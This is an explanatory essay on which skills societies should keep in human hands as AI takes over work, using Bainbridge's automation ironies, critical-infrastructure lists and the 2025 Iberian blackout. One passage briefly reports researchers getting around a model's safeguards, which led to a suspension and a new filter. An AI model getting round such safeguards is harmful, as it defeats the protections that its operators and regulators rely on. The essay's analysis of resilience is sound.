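# Which capabilities a civilization must keep in human hands

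## The question, the terms and the main positions

Artificial intelligence (AI) does a growing share of the work that once required trained people, such as reading medical scans and writing software. People who hand such work to a machine can get worse at it, and people who enter a trade after the handover may never learn it. This hardly matters for most skills, but it could matter a great deal for a few. People disagree about which skills those are, how deeply people need to know them, and how many people need that knowledge.

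A fairly mild case arose at the US Department of Defense in March 2026. After a dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation gave the department and its contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's products, including the language model Claude. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), one official describes staff going back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for some of the large-dataset searches that Claude used to run.

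The staff in that account still knew how to use spreadsheets, and they presumably remembered the old way of working, since Anthropic had announced its defense contract only the previous July. If the same order were given twenty years later, to people who had joined after the tool was introduced, it is much less clear that the work would only slow down.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and supersession

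Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person or group once had, because a machine now does the work. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, treats it as comparatively tractable. Deskilling is detectable when someone fails a test they used to pass, and the remedy, in principle, is to bring back the practice that the machine displaced.

Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) describes it as one of three dangers for trainee doctors. According to the summary in Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees*, the others are deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which trainees adopt the AI's mistakes. Someone who never learned a skill has no old practice to bring back and no earlier score to compare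 with, so the gap can stay hidden for as long as the machine keeps running.

Supersession occurs when AI gains abilities that no human expert has ever had. *Position: Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes supersession and deskilling as trends that make each other worse. Refresher courses don't address supersession, because a society could keep every skill it ever had and still be unable to understand what its machines are doing.

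A society can also keep a capability that one of its members loses. *The Age of De-Skilling* (Bownds, 2025) excerpts an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who argues that human capability lies in networks of people as well as in individuals. Nobody can make a pencil alone, since it takes foresters, millers, miners and chemists, yet pencils are plentiful. So one person's forgetting may be harmless if others remember, but a network can lose a capability when only one of its trades dies out.

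### Bainbridge's argument

The argument that automation undermines its own human backup goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. Designers automate what they can and leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators must then also monitor the system and take over when it fails.

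An operator who takes over from automatic controls needs skills that the job no longer exercises. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the controls may be a beginner again when he has to step in. His ability to diagnose faults also suffers, because people recall best what they use often and build up this knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Something has probably gone wrong with the plant when he takes over, so he needs more skill than usual at a time when he is likely to have less. Bainbridge also described never-skilling, in different terms, when she noted that the people minding the automated plants of her time were former manual operators and that later generations would not bring the same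 skills.

Monitoring is no easier, because even a motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms therefore have to do the monitoring, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A deeper problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because it was installed to decide faster and take more into account than a person can. He can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge thought that if a process was automated because human judgment was not good enough, its human monitor had an impossible task. Supersession raises the same problem in a stronger form.

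She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period each shift or practice on simulators, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. But she thought that a plant should shut down automatically if stopping it is simple and cheap. When a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, she thought the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the plant.

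Bainbridge reasoned from how skill works and said little about how fast it fades. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, extends her argument to software firms using today's AI. He argues that managers see plausible AI output and believe they have replaced a capability. They then hire fewer beginners, and discover what they have lost only when something breaks and nobody understands the system well enough to repair it. Rohde reviews existing findings and presents no new data, so this is a mechanism to look for, and how common it is remains an open question.

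### Four criteria

Bainbridge's exceptions already suggest that the answer varies from one function to the next. Four criteria help to sort the cases.

- Criticality is how much harm follows, and how soon, when a function stops. When the Pentagon banned Claude, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), it would consider exemptions only for "mission-critical activities" in direct support of national security operations.
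- Redundancy is the number of independent ways to perform a function. A company with two AI suppliers and a staffed telephone line has three ways to answer its customers, provided that they do not all fail together.
- Substitutability is whether another tool, system, supplier or method can do what the human skill does. A pocket calculator can stand in for long division on paper.
- Relearning time is the time it takes to restore a lost skill to working level. US rules, as Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report, require a reactor operator who has worked too few shifts in a quarter to complete 40 supervised hours before resuming.

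A critical function has to continue, but people don't necessarily have to perform it. Responding to a reactor fault that runs its course in seconds is about as critical as a function can be, yet the fault happens too fast for human skill at the controls to help.

Several backups can also give less protection than their number suggests. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had service problems, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that recovery took two to three hours. A customer who paid for all three as insurance was less protected than he thought. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several systems that people counted on to back each other up. It is unclear whether this was one. xAI's problems followed an outage at a Memphis data center, Anthropic rents computing capacity from that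 data center's owner, and some users guessed that customers who had lost service then overloaded OpenAI. But ITWeb's *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026), a vendor's article, lists a different cause for each provider.

Substitutability depends on what needs replacing. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. In the article Air Force Times carried, a contractor's chief executive says certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. A substitute may therefore exist for a year or more before anyone is allowed to use it.

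Relearning time matters only in comparison with the tolerable interruption, which is the longest a society can go without a function before serious harm. A good longbowman took years to train, but modern armies don't need longbowmen. A skill can lapse if people can relearn it before its absence does serious harm, as when relearning takes a week and everyone can wait a month. When relearning takes years and nobody can wait a day, either some people must already have the skill or something else must cover the gap, because training that begins on the day of the failure cannot protect the decisions made before it takes effect.

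### A fallback when AI fails, and a check while it works

People may want to keep a skill for two different purposes. One is to have a fallback, meaning whatever performs the function when the usual AI system cannot. The other is to be able to judge the AI's work while the system is working normally.

The case for a fallback depends partly on how often the AI is unavailable. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) gives figures from a firm that counts users' outage reports. The number of days on which reports about a leading AI platform exceeded ten times their normal level rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude alone accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and user reports don't measure actual downtime, so the rise is weak evidence about AI services in general. It does show that a business built around a single tool should expect disruptions.

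To judge the AI's work, people need verification capacity, which is the ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. A more reliable power supply or a second supplier weakens the case for a human fallback, but people must still judge the work, since a model that never goes offline can still be wrong. Supersession threatens judgment before it threatens the fallback, because people may struggle to assess work that no expert could have done, even if they could still run a cruder version of the service by hand.

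The two purposes also interact. The most useful treatment of this is a model by Gan and Gan, an economist and an AI-safety researcher. Suppose an organization uses an automated checker, and its staff catch some of the errors the checker misses. If the checker improves, it leaves fewer errors for the staff, so each hour of practice helps them catch fewer errors, and the organization reasonably cuts back on practice. If the checker then fails, the staff perform worse than they would have if they had worked with a less accurate one. In a numerical illustration, an organization with a weak checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 percent at the moment it fails. With the best checker, the figures are 99.3 percent and 21.5 percent.

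Those numbers are calculated from assumed values and don't describe an actual workplace. The gap also shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods, because rebuilding starts at once in the model, and the effect can reverse where a tool makes expert interpretation more valuable. Staff can also partly make up for the lost skill by tolerating more false alarms. Raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent raises detection at the moment of failure from 21.5 to 50.6 percent. The mechanism is still worrying because it doesn't depend on carelessness. The managers foresee the loss and choose it. The loss arises because people use the same skill for daily checking and as a fallback. If people mattered only as a fallback, a better checker would not by itself make their expertise less valuable. An organization that pays for expertise only as far as it improves daily checking can therefore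 lose its fallback without making a separate decision to give it up.

None of this requires people to keep doing all the old work by hand. *The generative paradox* (2026) rejects manual performance for its own sake and calls for enough human capability, spread widely enough, for independent challenge, recovery, teaching and innovation. Gan and Gan also allow that simulations or exercises might replace routine work as the source of skill, if tests show that people learn from them.

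### Three positions

The ICML paper *Position* proposes keeping a targeted set of technical skills to preserve "strategic resilience", a society's ability to hold on to power over critical systems "relative to advanced AI". Ordinary contingency planning accepts any backup that works, but if the worry is the AI itself, a backup that only another AI can run does not help much. The paper calls for a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve but leaves threat modeling, skill measurement and policy as future work, so the skills to be kept are still largely unspecified. Its own premises also raise a difficulty, because keeping today's skills alive is a fair answer to deskilling, but it is hard to see how it answers supersession, where today's best experts are already behind AI.

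*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a philosophy paper for a 2026 conference, begins somewhere else entirely. There seems to be nothing wrong with a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator. There does seem to be something wrong with relying on a language model to choose whom to date, or to write one's first academic essay. The theory puts the difference down to autonomy: people should avoid deskilling in the skills that make up their individual or collective autonomy. It counts three kinds as fundamental:

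- general capacities for making informed decisions over the course of a life;
- the skills a community needs to reach democratic decisions and to go on doing so;
- capacities that AI cannot simulate in the first place, such as moral cognition and decisions about values.

The four arguments for the view appeal to unhealthy dependence, an electromagnetic pulse (a burst of energy that would knock out electronics), the human value of autonomy, and the right to an open future, roughly the idea that children should reach adulthood with their choices still open. The pulse argument fits poorly with the others. A pulse would disable calculators as well as chatbots, so if it is a reason to keep a skill, it seems to be a reason to keep long division, which the theory seemed to allow people to lose. The appeal to what AI cannot simulate has a different weakness, because it depends on a claim about machines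 that could turn out to be false. The arguments from autonomy and the open future do not depend on AI failing at anything, and they provide most of the support for the view.

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, presents a strong version of that line of thought. He imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests and decides better than people do, and he compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian runs the affairs of someone who cannot. People would lose the capacity to decide for themselves, and Krook assumes that nothing could compensate them for it. On that assumption, the four criteria are of little use, because no benefit could outweigh the loss. People who count autonomy as one good among several still have to ask which decisions matter, and how much. The communication scholar Charles Ess adds that people who never learned what autonomy was would not suffer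 from its absence, so a measure based on complaints would not detect the problem.

In *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM, Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, gives a more practical list. His "non-negotiable" skills include verifying a calculation, writing clearly and analyzing information. His reason is that people must be able to account for their actions. By this standard, people can use a calculator as long as they are able to check its answer.

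Others are content to let many skills go as long as something else keeps people safe. The physician Samir Grover expects some never-skilling in medicine and thinks it inefficient to insist on manual performance where a safe, regulated, automated solution exists. For him, the task is to decide which skills to drop and which to maintain at a baseline. *“Deskilling” and AI as a Tool*, a blog post, argues more broadly that the skills a job demands have always changed, and dismisses the pilot who saves a failing aircraft as an unrepresentative example. Bainbridge's point that the human is there precisely to handle rare emergencies is a good reply. Still, the evidence gives this camp some support. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds the field evidence of AI deskilling thin, with one contested medical study at its center, and contrasts it with a large body of contrary evidence from earlier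 technologies.

In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications. This is one surgeon's recollection, and he adds that people have to work towards such solutions. His account also leaves out the years when the old skill was already becoming rarer and the new instruments could not yet replace it.

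## National lists of critical functions, and the skills behind them

Deciding which skills to keep requires a list of functions that must not stop. Governments already have such lists, though they wrote them with terrorism, storms and cyberattacks in mind. The main American list is the 55 National Critical Functions, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, published in April 2019.

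### From assets to functions

The United States first tried to list assets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate important ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the resulting database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered individual subway stations. The department later tightened its criteria, and by May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets. However, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told auditors that the results were of little use.

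Better criteria would not have entirely solved the problem, because a substation's importance depends on what else could do its job. Allied planners in the Second World War had similar trouble identifying the factories that the Axis war economy could not do without. Their bombers often hit the chosen factories, but in many cases Axis producers found ways to manage without them.

CISA's *National Critical Functions* starts from what infrastructure does. It defines critical functions as those so vital that their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. "Corruption" includes cases where a service keeps running but gives wrong results, which call for a way to verify results as well as a fallback.

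To draw up the set, CISA (2019) went through repeated rounds of drafting with all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, the federal agencies responsible for them, and state, local and tribal governments. A count by GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives the size of the four categories:

- "connect" has nine functions, such as internet routing and satellite positioning;
- "distribute" has nine, such as transmitting electricity and moving cargo by rail;
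- "manage" has 24, such as handling hazardous material and wastewater;
- "supply" has 13, such as providing water and housing.

A heading like "supply water" is too broad to plan with, so CISA breaks each function into sub-functions and then into the systems, assets and components that deliver them. Kolasky (2021), who ran the CISA center responsible for the work, counted 294 primary and 1,059 secondary sub-functions, and 3,319 at all levels, in *Status Update on the National Critical Functions*. Analysts can then work backward from an outcome the country would not tolerate, such as Kolasky's example of 100,000 customers without power for more than 48 hours. This example comes close to defining a limit on tolerable interruption, and anyone deciding which skills to keep would need a similar threshold for each function.

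The future of the 55 functions is uncertain. The White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in March 2025, called them and five similar frameworks "overlapping and overbroad" and gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to propose changes. The same month, the department abolished the council through which government and industry had conferred in confidence, though Smart Cities Dive reports that it has since proposed a replacement. In April 2026 the administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million, according to Security Management's *White House Budget Proposal Would Spike Spending for Defense*. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, promises a National Risk Register but does not mention the 55 functions.

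### The European lists

The European Union (EU) uses its list to identify particular organizations. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2450* (2023) names essential services in eleven sectors, and national governments use it to assess risks. Under the EU's *CER directive* (2022), on the resilience of critical entities, governments then had until 17 July 2026 to identify the most important organizations. An organization qualifies if it provides an essential service, operates and has its infrastructure in the country, and would cause significant disruption if an incident struck it. It must then by law take measures to stay resilient, whereas the American system relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. In September 2025, Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reported that most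 governments had yet to implement the directive.

Finland's Security Strategy for Society is broader and shorter. Its seven vital functions include psychological resilience and the functional capacity of the population and services, alongside defense and infrastructure. The strategy thus treats the condition of the people as part of what the state must protect, but its functions are still far more general than individual skills.

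### What the lists leave out

The three lists give little information about which human abilities keep these functions going. Kolasky includes "skilled labor dependence" among 14 examples of vulnerabilities. CISA also tracked workforce concerns as a risk to the functions during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it was worried that skilled people might be absent. A deeper loss of skill is possible even in a fully staffed plant, if none of its workers could run it without the software.

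The lists also contain little information about how much of each function AI already performs. Kolasky describes work on how new technologies change the risks, but his two examples are 5G networks and encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

In July 2026, Europe made the most direct attempt to fill both gaps. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 13(5) of Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2026) encourages critical organizations to stay able to operate hardware by hand if "automated or AI-driven systems fail or are tampered with". It also recommends competency frameworks, succession planning, and a roster of extra staff for emergencies. It says organizations should keep lists of the categories of staff who perform critical functions, including contractors.

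This is progress, although the guidelines are not binding. The staff lists belong to a chapter on employee security, which is mostly about access rights and background checks. They would show who can enter the control room, but an organization would also have to test what those people can do there. The Commission also recommends automating error-prone tasks as one way to prevent human error. An operator who follows both pieces of advice will automate the difficult work and then expect people to be ready to do it by hand, which Bainbridge warned against.

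The American strategy of June 2026 does not go as far. In it, the White House calls for an infrastructure workforce strategy that values "skills, readiness, and surge capacity" and for faster training in critical trades. The document treats AI as a way to modernize infrastructure and does not discuss what happens if infrastructure comes to depend on AI.

### From drinking water to five skills

Drinking water is an example of how a critical function could be broken down into skills. Suppose a town of 100,000 people takes its water from a river. It has one treatment plant, with tanks that hold about a day's supply. Software with an AI component sets the chemical doses and schedules the pumps. Supplying the town requires five skills: treating the water, running the pumps, repairing pipes, testing samples in a laboratory, and maintaining the control software.

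The table scores each skill from 1 to 3 on the four criteria, with higher scores meaning a stronger reason to keep it. Depending on the criterion, a 3 means that serious harm follows within days, the town has no second way to do the job, nothing else can stand in for the skill, or relearning takes a year or more. The scores are illustrative judgments about an imaginary town, and a water engineer could fairly dispute any of them.

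| Skill | Criticality | Redundancy | Substitutability | Relearning time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating water without the software | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Maintaining the control software | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Repairing pipes | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Running pumps by hand | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Testing samples | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Treatment comes first because the town has one plant, and badly treated water can make people ill. The operator must judge how much chemical to add as the river changes, and yesterday's dose may be wrong after a storm. A newcomer could need a year to see the river in every season. The town can bring in a portable treatment unit or tell people to boil their water, so treatment doesn't score 3 on substitutability. The Commission suggests such units, along with backup wells and storage tanks, but drinking water must still meet EU quality standards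 during a disruption, so somebody has to know how to run the portable unit and check the water it produces.

Control software gets only a 2 for criticality, assuming operators can run the plant by hand while someone repairs the software. If they can no longer do that, software maintenance rises to a 3, the same score as treatment. The value of one skill therefore depends on whether the town has kept another, which a table that scores each skill separately can't show.

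Pipe repair is the clearest example of how repairing infrastructure takes different skills from operating it. An AI system might work out from pressure readings roughly where a main has burst, but a crew still has to find the right valves, dig up the street, fit a new section and disinfect it before anyone drinks the water. The crew also needs spare parts and some idea of where old maps are wrong. The Commission therefore tells operators to secure repair capacity and to consider larger stocks of parts and contracts for sharing equipment and staff within their sector. Such contracts help much less when a hard frost breaks pipes across the whole region than when a single pipe bursts.

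Pumping's low total is misleading. A technician might learn to start and balance the pumps by hand in a week, but the tanks run dry in a day, so somebody must already know how. All five skills take longer than a day to learn. When a function can be interrupted only this briefly, relearning time hardly helps to decide whether a skill is needed. It is a better guide to how much effort the skill will take to keep. Written instructions and a regular drill may be enough for pumping, while manual treatment probably needs operators who run the plant by hand for part of every season.

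Laboratory testing comes last because other laboratories can do it. That ranking would be right if the laboratory mattered only as a fallback, but people also use laboratory tests to find out whether the software has been choosing the wrong dose. For that purpose, only a laboratory that does not rely on the same software counts as a second way. If one AI system both sets the doses and interprets the samples, a single mistake could affect both. The town can send its samples elsewhere, but the people who test them should be able to do so without help from the town's software supplier. The method therefore needs two rounds of scoring, one for fallback capacity and one for verification capacity.

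On these assumptions, the town should have its own operators who can run treatment and pumping manually, and its own crews who can repair pipes. It could share software specialists and an independent laboratory with its neighbors.

The four criteria omit how likely people are to lose each skill. Pipe repair is important, but for now the skill is in little danger from AI because pipes keep bursting and crews get constant practice. Operators of an automated plant may go for years without choosing a dose themselves. Manual treatment is both important and easy to lose, which makes it the first candidate for deliberate practice. To compare every function this way, a government would need to record how much of the work AI does, which the national lists don't include.

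### Where the scoring can go wrong

Small changes in the assumptions can reorder the table. If the town builds a pipe to a neighboring network that could supply all its water, the redundancy score for both treatment and control software falls from 3 to 1, and their totals drop to 9 and 8. Pipe repair stays at 9 because the town depends on one more pipe, so it now ties with treatment. The ranking depends on the town's circumstances as much as on the skills, so a national list could set the questions, but its rankings would fit individual towns poorly.

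Dependencies between functions are harder to score. The plant needs electricity and chemicals, which other people supply, and a skill such as restoring power after a blackout may do more for the town's water than anything in the table. Dependencies can also run through places that seem unimportant. According to the Congressional Research Service, a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019 led the governor to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the state's gas distribution system from collapsing. Car makers temporarily stopped production. The utility found that it had maintained the equipment properly and that high winds had made a routine release of gas dangerous. The station would probably have received a low score if it had been assessed by itself.

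Some skills seem only modestly important to any one function but matter because so many functions need them. Kolasky notes that certain operating systems help to deliver most of the 55 functions, and that several functions use the same industrial control components. Those functions must also rely on the same people to repair the components. Ten utilities might each give control software skills a middling score because they can call in a contractor. If all ten plan to call the same contractor, an attack on the shared component would leave most of them waiting. A skill's score should therefore reflect the total demand for it across functions, including how many functions could need it in the same week.

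Lists also attract pressure from people with something to gain. In March 2020 CISA issued guidelines on critical workers to help states decide who could be exempt from pandemic closures. The guidelines were advisory, but some business leaders cited them as authority to keep workplaces open, sometimes over the objections of labor groups and local officials. Mondaq's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* warns that adding sectors to the 55 functions or removing them could affect industries such as water and energy. This is only indirect evidence of lobbying. Companies may also press to be left off a list if inclusion brings duties and costs, as it does in the EU. A list of protected skills would face the same problem, since most professions could find a reason to call their skills indispensable. Weak claims would be easier to spot if each profession had to state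 how much interruption is tolerable and show that no substitute could keep within that limit.

Finally, lists go out of date. A Department of Homeland Security review in 2021 considered new sectors for space and the bioeconomy but formally recommended neither. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, still placed data centers and space-based systems within the existing communications and information technology sectors in testimony to a House subcommittee that April. The EU's 2023 list already names cloud computing, data centers and ground stations for space services. A new service can often go under an old heading, as these did, but the heading doesn't show that the work now requires different skills. Some new kinds of work have no heading to go under. For example, evaluating AI systems, which other functions increasingly rely on, has no entry of its own in either the American or the EU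 list.

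## The 2025 Iberian blackout: when AI and other systems fail together

Critical functions can fail together, but in a list each one is scored as if the others were still running. At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, a blackout stopped many of them at once across mainland Spain and Portugal. According to Bialek (2026), 55 million people lost power in Europe's largest blackout since Italy's in 2003. Euronews (2026) reports that it cut telephone and internet connections, halted trains and shut businesses for up to ten hours.

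Investigators did not identify AI as a cause of the blackout, but the event bears on whether AI tends to be unavailable just when people need their own skills. If AI services failed at random, people would mostly have to manage without them on ordinary days, when they had power and could phone colleagues for help. But if AI fails along with other systems, people have to rely on their own skills during a rare and severe emergency, when power and phones may be out too.

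### How the grid failed

The grid collapsed because its voltage rose too high. Too much reactive power, the part of the power flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields but does no useful work, raises voltage. Power plants can hold the voltage down by absorbing the surplus. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that disconnected stopped absorbing it. Each disconnection also reduced the power carried by the transmission lines, and lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power. The voltage then rose further, and protective equipment disconnected more plants.

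*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the timings of the collapse. At 12:32:57 the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada. Nineteen seconds later it lost 727 megawatts in Badajoz, and a second after that 928 across five provinces. Two seconds later the peninsula's grid fell out of sync with the rest of Europe's. By 12:33:30, 33 seconds after the loss in Granada, the Spanish mainland had no voltage.

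The automatic defenses disconnected customers, as engineers had designed them to do when a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency. But this fault was excess voltage. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, Comité de análisis 28A's *Informe no confidencial Comite de analisis 28A*, disconnecting customers may have made it worse by further reducing the load on the lines.

Human skill could not have done much in those seconds either. Operators in Spain switched their reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage dipped. At 12:32 they had about 58 percent of the reactor capacity connected, ENTSO-E found, and no time to connect the rest. Bainbridge thought that failures which unfold within seconds need an automatic response, and the blackout supports her. ENTSO-E's recommendations include voltage control that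 adjusts automatically as conditions change.

People had better chances to intervene earlier. A generating unit due to help control voltage in the south became unavailable on the afternoon of 27 April, and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, did not replace it. After power swings at 12:03 and 12:19 the next day, the operator called up another unit, but it needed an hour and a half to start. The previous day's decision about how much spare capacity to arrange probably mattered more than how anyone reacted at 12:33.

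### Black start

A black start is the restart of a grid, or part of one, that has no power. Most large power stations need outside electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any. Operators therefore begin with plants that can start without it, which in Spain are hydroelectric. Red Eléctrica and the plant owners already had restart plans for seven zones. In each zone, a few plants energize a small, separate section of the network, called an island. Operators add gas-fired plants and customers to it in steps, because too much demand slows the generators and can make the island collapse. Once two islands are large and steady enough, operators join them.

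Spain also had help from its neighbors. The Comité de análisis 28A records that power from France reached Hernani, in the Basque Country, at 12:44, and that power from Morocco arrived at 13:04. The first customers, with a load of 31 megawatts at Irún, got their power back at 13:07. The southern island then lost its Moroccan supply, and operators had to restart it at 14:34. Operators first joined two islands at 17:49. Portugal, whose only land border is with Spain, received no power from outside until 18:36.

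About half of Spanish demand was restored by 22:30 and 99.95 percent by 07:00 the next day. The high-voltage grid recovered before some of the customers it supplied. Power Peak Digest reports that Portugal's grid was restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, after some early black-start attempts had failed.

The committee says people in Spain and abroad admired the speed of the restart, but it also found faults that slowed the work. Several plants required to start without outside power could not do so stably and had to wait for power from elsewhere. Some distribution companies could not operate substations remotely even after power had reached them, so crews drove out to switch them by hand and had trouble communicating with their control centers. Remote control normally makes most of these trips unnecessary, but it failed when a great many substations needed attention at once. The companies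 therefore needed enough skilled crews, and the crews had to know the plan well enough to keep working when they could not reach anyone.

CCOO Industria's *El 28A evidencia un sistema sostenido por el sobreesfuerzo de sus plantillas*, a trade union's account, gives much of the credit for the restart to the preparation and experience of the technical teams. The union has an interest in saying so, and one successful restart cannot show how much of the recovery was due to the crews and how much to electricity from France. The failures are more informative, because some of the plants that could not start without outside power had presumably looked like reliable fallbacks until they were needed.

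EU rules require plants that provide black start, the ability to restart without power from the grid, to test it at least every three years. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the ENTSO-E panel, called the recovery "quite rapid". According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring, coordination*, he still wants more of these tests and telecommunications that keep working for at least 24 hours in a widespread outage. The tests also give staff some practice, but by starting one plant under normal conditions, they don't practice joining several separately powered parts of the grid while the phones are failing.

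### Three kinds of interruption

A repair crew in Extremadura with no signal could not have used a language model in an Irish data center, even though the model would have kept running during the blackout. The crew might have used a smaller model on a laptop to understand the restart plan until the battery ran out, but somebody would still have had to go to the substation and operate the switch.

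Interruptions of AI fall into three kinds, and each demands different skills.

- In an AI-only outage, the AI service is unavailable while power, telephones and other software still work. People have to do the job with another tool or an older method, and decide which work can wait.
- In a general outage, AI becomes unavailable together with power or networks. People have to work without remote control, online manuals or outside advice, and some of them must know how to restart what has stopped.
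- In a silent error, the AI keeps running and gives wrong results that nobody notices. People need verification capacity, and they need to use it on days when nothing seems to be wrong.

An AI-only outage can happen without a technical fault. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using them, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

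Most users probably lost little. They had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, and Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* notes that Anthropic's other models stayed available. The effect also depended on how customers had set up their software. LLM Gateway, a company that passes requests to many different models, told its customers in *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended* that requests naming Fable 5 would return an error. Its automatic routing would skip the model, so customers who already used that option could carry on.

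The organizations that used Mythos 5 to defend against cyberattacks found it harder to replace, since Anthropic rates it above any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Some American organizations regained access after the government approved it on 26 June, but others waited longer.

When Fable 5 came back, it had a new filter to block the reported technique, which also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic sent the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also planned to move Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions to paid credits after 7 July. Android Authority (2026) reports that the company extended subscribers' access to 12 July after complaints. A customer can therefore lose part of a service, or the ability to afford it, while the service is running normally. Three days is too short to lose a skill, so the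 episode is evidence about substitutability, not deskilling.

Silent errors are harder to illustrate because they can go undetected. The blackout involved something similar in a much simpler machine. One generating unit in southern Spain was running and being paid to control voltage. The Comité de análisis 28A found that it behaved visibly differently from the other units, and from how it had behaved in an earlier episode of high voltage. The units as a group also seem to have absorbed less reactive power than Red Eléctrica expected, so operators had less voltage control than they were counting on.

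AI adds another difficulty because its wrong answers can be well written. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) draws on research from several professions to argue that fluent, confident output can lead people to accept flawed conclusions too soon. Deskilling would make silent errors harder to catch the longer people had relied on AI. The paper synthesizes other work and doesn't measure how often this happens. Adding a second AI model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it may make the same mistake as the first.

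### Why average availability is a poor guide

An AI service that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. That downtime could be spread across the year as two five-minute failures a week, which people can wait out. It could also come as a single outage during a regional blackout, when people may need trained staff and a plan to manage without the service.

What matters is how likely the fallback is to be down when the AI is down:

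P(both down) = P(AI down) × P(fallback down, given that AI is down)

A water company might plan to telephone an engineer when its AI fails. If the telephones are down 1 percent of the time and their failures are unrelated to the AI's, the company has neither for about five minutes a year. But if half of the AI's downtime comes from blackouts that also cut off the telephones, it has neither for more than four hours a year, about fifty times as long. These figures are invented, but the average availability of each system is the same in both cases, so multiplying the two averages would underestimate the danger in the second.

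A working fallback can also be too small. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many of the machines could no longer start normally, so technicians had to repair them by hand, one at a time. A company with enough technicians to handle an ordinary week's crashes may have far too few when most of its computers fail on one morning.

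Silent errors do not lower the availability figure, so a service that answers every request promptly but gets a tenth of them wrong counts as fully available.

### Waiting for the service to return

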